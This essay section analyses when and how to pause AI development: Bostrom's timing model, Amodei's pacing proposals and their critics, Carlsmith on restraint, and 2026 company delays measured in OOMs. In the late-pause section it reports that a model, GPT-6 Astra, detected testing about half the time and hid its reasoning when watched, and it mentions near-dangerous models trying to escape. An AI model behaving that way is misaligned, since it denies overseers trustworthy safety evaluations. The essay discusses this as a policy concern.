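The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how long to wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everybody, then increases life expectancy compared with never launching it if

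(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People go on dying in the meantime, at a rate of 1 in 40 a year if the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom's model balances the two. A simple version of it assumes that research cuts the risk by the same percentage every year. It is then best to launch once the risk has fallen to

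(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + k)

where 0.025 and 0.0007 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k is −ln(1 − yearly cut). Starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe, this gives:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
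| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom also finds that the best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon drops, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. At speeds in between, the best wait is usually a single-digit number of years. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, and expecting a much better life after superintelligence usually shortens it.

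Bostrom's advice for many settings is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This makes sense if safety research is much more productive once researchers can study the real system, because a year of research at that stage reduces the risk more than an earlier year would. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, likewise describes a pause at the very end as possibly sensible but risky.

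The calculation leaves out future generations, for whom extinction would be a far greater loss than a few decades' delay. Bostrom acknowledges this, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. He also cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that wider perspective. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

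### How little room a late pause leaves

A pause that begins close to the danger level leaves the least margin. If 0.5 OOMs remain when the cap starts, threefold yearly progress would use them up in about a year, and the fourteenfold progress that AI assistance might bring would do so in about five months. Overestimating the gap by half an OOM would mean the cap came too late, whereas with 3 OOMs left, the same error would use up only a sixth of the margin.

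Breakout time is also shortest near the danger level, and the systems that safety researchers want to study may themselves be able to speed up progress.

Developers would also have to recognise the right moment to pause from safety tests that are getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

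Rodriguez likes the logic of safety checkpoints, since they hold a model back only for as long as a problem lasts. But they usually apply when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then hackers could steal it or it might try to escape. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, which starts the pause after somebody has built AGI. Building AGI may be the step that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse.

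A late pause needs much better preparation than an early one. Inspectors would have to be in place, the model's parameters would have to be secure, and governments would need permission to act within days. Without those, I think the extra value of studying stronger models is unlikely to make up for the risk of overshooting.

### The case against pausing

Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. If safe superintelligence would prevent most of them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In the simple version of his model, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, one more year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. By that standard, Amodei's belief that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk would easily justify waiting, but someone who expects little from alignment research would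 have to reject the delay.

A pause may also be hard to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, from the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argues that a temporary pause has a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban in practice. Heninger found some support for this in his historical search, which showed that temporary bans on technologies often become permanent. If that happened with AI, society could permanently lose its benefits, although those who think superintelligence would be fatal might welcome that.

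Badly designed rules could make AI development more dangerous. *We're Not Ready* warns that loopholes could turn regulation into an honour system, in which cautious people leave AI development and careless ones race ahead. Rules that restricted deployment but not training might have the same effect. Capabilities would then get further ahead of protective measures.

Companies face a version of this problem when they pause alone. Rodriguez explains that if OpenAI stops for a month, its competitors normally gain about a month. A competitor that has fully automated its research by then could gain several months. She adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

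### Amodei and his critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first, and he doesn't want to lose its benefits. He believes companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

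He does want to slow down, and by September he had three steps in mind. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In November he added proposals for American legislation. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building successive generations of AI without any human understanding or control.

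*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's reply. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

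Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time safety requires. Amodei seems to think domestic measures could make the risk very small. Lifland expects reducing the risk that far to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which would probably make an international agreement necessary. Neither can measure how long alignment research will take. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months would make little difference unless it led to a longer agreement.

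In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei still opposed it, his case would depend on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident, or of why Anthropic would notice in time if that confidence were misplaced.

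I think that is the most important question to ask him. A promise to stop if development becomes unsafe is a plan to pause late, and it relies on the same safety tests that models are learning to recognise.

### When restraint helps and when it backfires

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) starts from the fact that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. If developers reach each new level of capability before they know how to make it safe, they will fail. He argues that people who accept that this could happen but rule out restraint are planning to die if it does. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing speed appears in several of the compute forecasts, works at Anthropic but writes here for himself.

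He therefore supports building the ability to stop, even though governments may never need it. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would hold back a good deal, particularly near transformative AI, and would accept some delay in the benefits. But he doubts whether real governments can do this well.

Algorithms are much harder to restrain than compute, so he thinks an agreement between countries that distrust each other may last only a limited time. Restraint is most likely to help if few chips fall outside the agreement and developers use the time for safety research.

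Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving further progress once it is safe ("green-lighting"). A halt is easier to design, but if it can't hold everywhere for long, governments soon have to decide who may continue and under what conditions. Countries that evaluate models together may have to share algorithms and other secrets. They would resist this, and the sharing could concentrate AI development in one place.

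His two main worries are this concentration of power and unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments. He also thinks a clumsy restriction could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or leave an overhang that society isn't ready for. A regulator can reduce some of these risks by starting with monitoring and narrow limits, but it can't avoid them all, because stricter enforcement usually gives somebody more power.

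### What people proposed and did in 2026

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, it used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. If the pause lasted three weeks and stopped all progress at the company, then at 1.2 OOMs a year it saved 1.2 × 3 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.07 OOMs. It probably saved less, because research on methods could continue.

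Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches notes that the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. In Lifland's modelling, the six weeks push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. At normal growth rates, two or three days amount to less than 0.01 OOMs, and six weeks would amount to only 0.14 OOMs even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped.

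Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Lifland expects this rule to slow progress more than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, Lifland estimates, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

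Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. His estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He favors a longer wait.

In August the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow American companies:

- a temporary pause on all improvements to frontier models, including internal ones
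- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies publish openly (perhaps 25%)
- a ban on using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended
- a maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors

The group thinks that the government could require pacing almost immediately, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. It considers the risk limit the best option if regulators can run it competently. Its example limit of less than 1% existential risk a month still seems very high to me, because a company at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%.

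The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities. If the company had been using 64%, that would be a 13-fold cut. With the same illustrative values as before, the compute reallocation formula implies that progress would be about 6.8 times slower, which saves about 1 OOM a year.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, is far more ambitious. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including trying to thwart American plans. The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when the American government realises that it can't control AI while the race continues.

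Halting improvements in AI methods for five years would prevent 2.4 OOMs of progress toward superintelligence, if those methods would otherwise become three times as efficient each year. If developers also kept their training runs from growing with the chip supply over those five years, the total would be 5.9 OOMs for as long as the agreement held.

The table converts each delay into OOMs at the normal rate of 1.2 a year. The estimates are rough, and they assume that developers don't catch up afterwards:

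| Measure | What it limits | Assumed length or delay | OOMs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Its biggest training run | 3 weeks | Up to 0.07 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one run | 2 days to 6 weeks | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | New models in its own capabilities research | 2 to 4 weeks | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait | New models in capabilities research at all American frontier companies | 2 to 5 months | 0.2 to 0.5 |
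| Minimum compute shares | Compute for capabilities at American companies | 1 year | About 1 |
| Full American pause | All improvements to frontier models | 1 year | Up to 1.2 |
| Plan A | Software progress in both countries | 5 years | 2.4, or 5.9 with unused chips |

The companies' own measures save very little compared with a gap that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. They also slow only the company that adopts them, so the world's best model may advance just as fast. They are probably most useful as practice and for the security work that companies finish before training resumes. Lifland likes Anthropic's waiting period partly for this reason.

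Government measures are large enough to matter if the danger level is 1 or 2 orders of magnitude away. Plan A puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better for the United States to slow its own companies first and bring in other countries as soon as possible. This would slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models.
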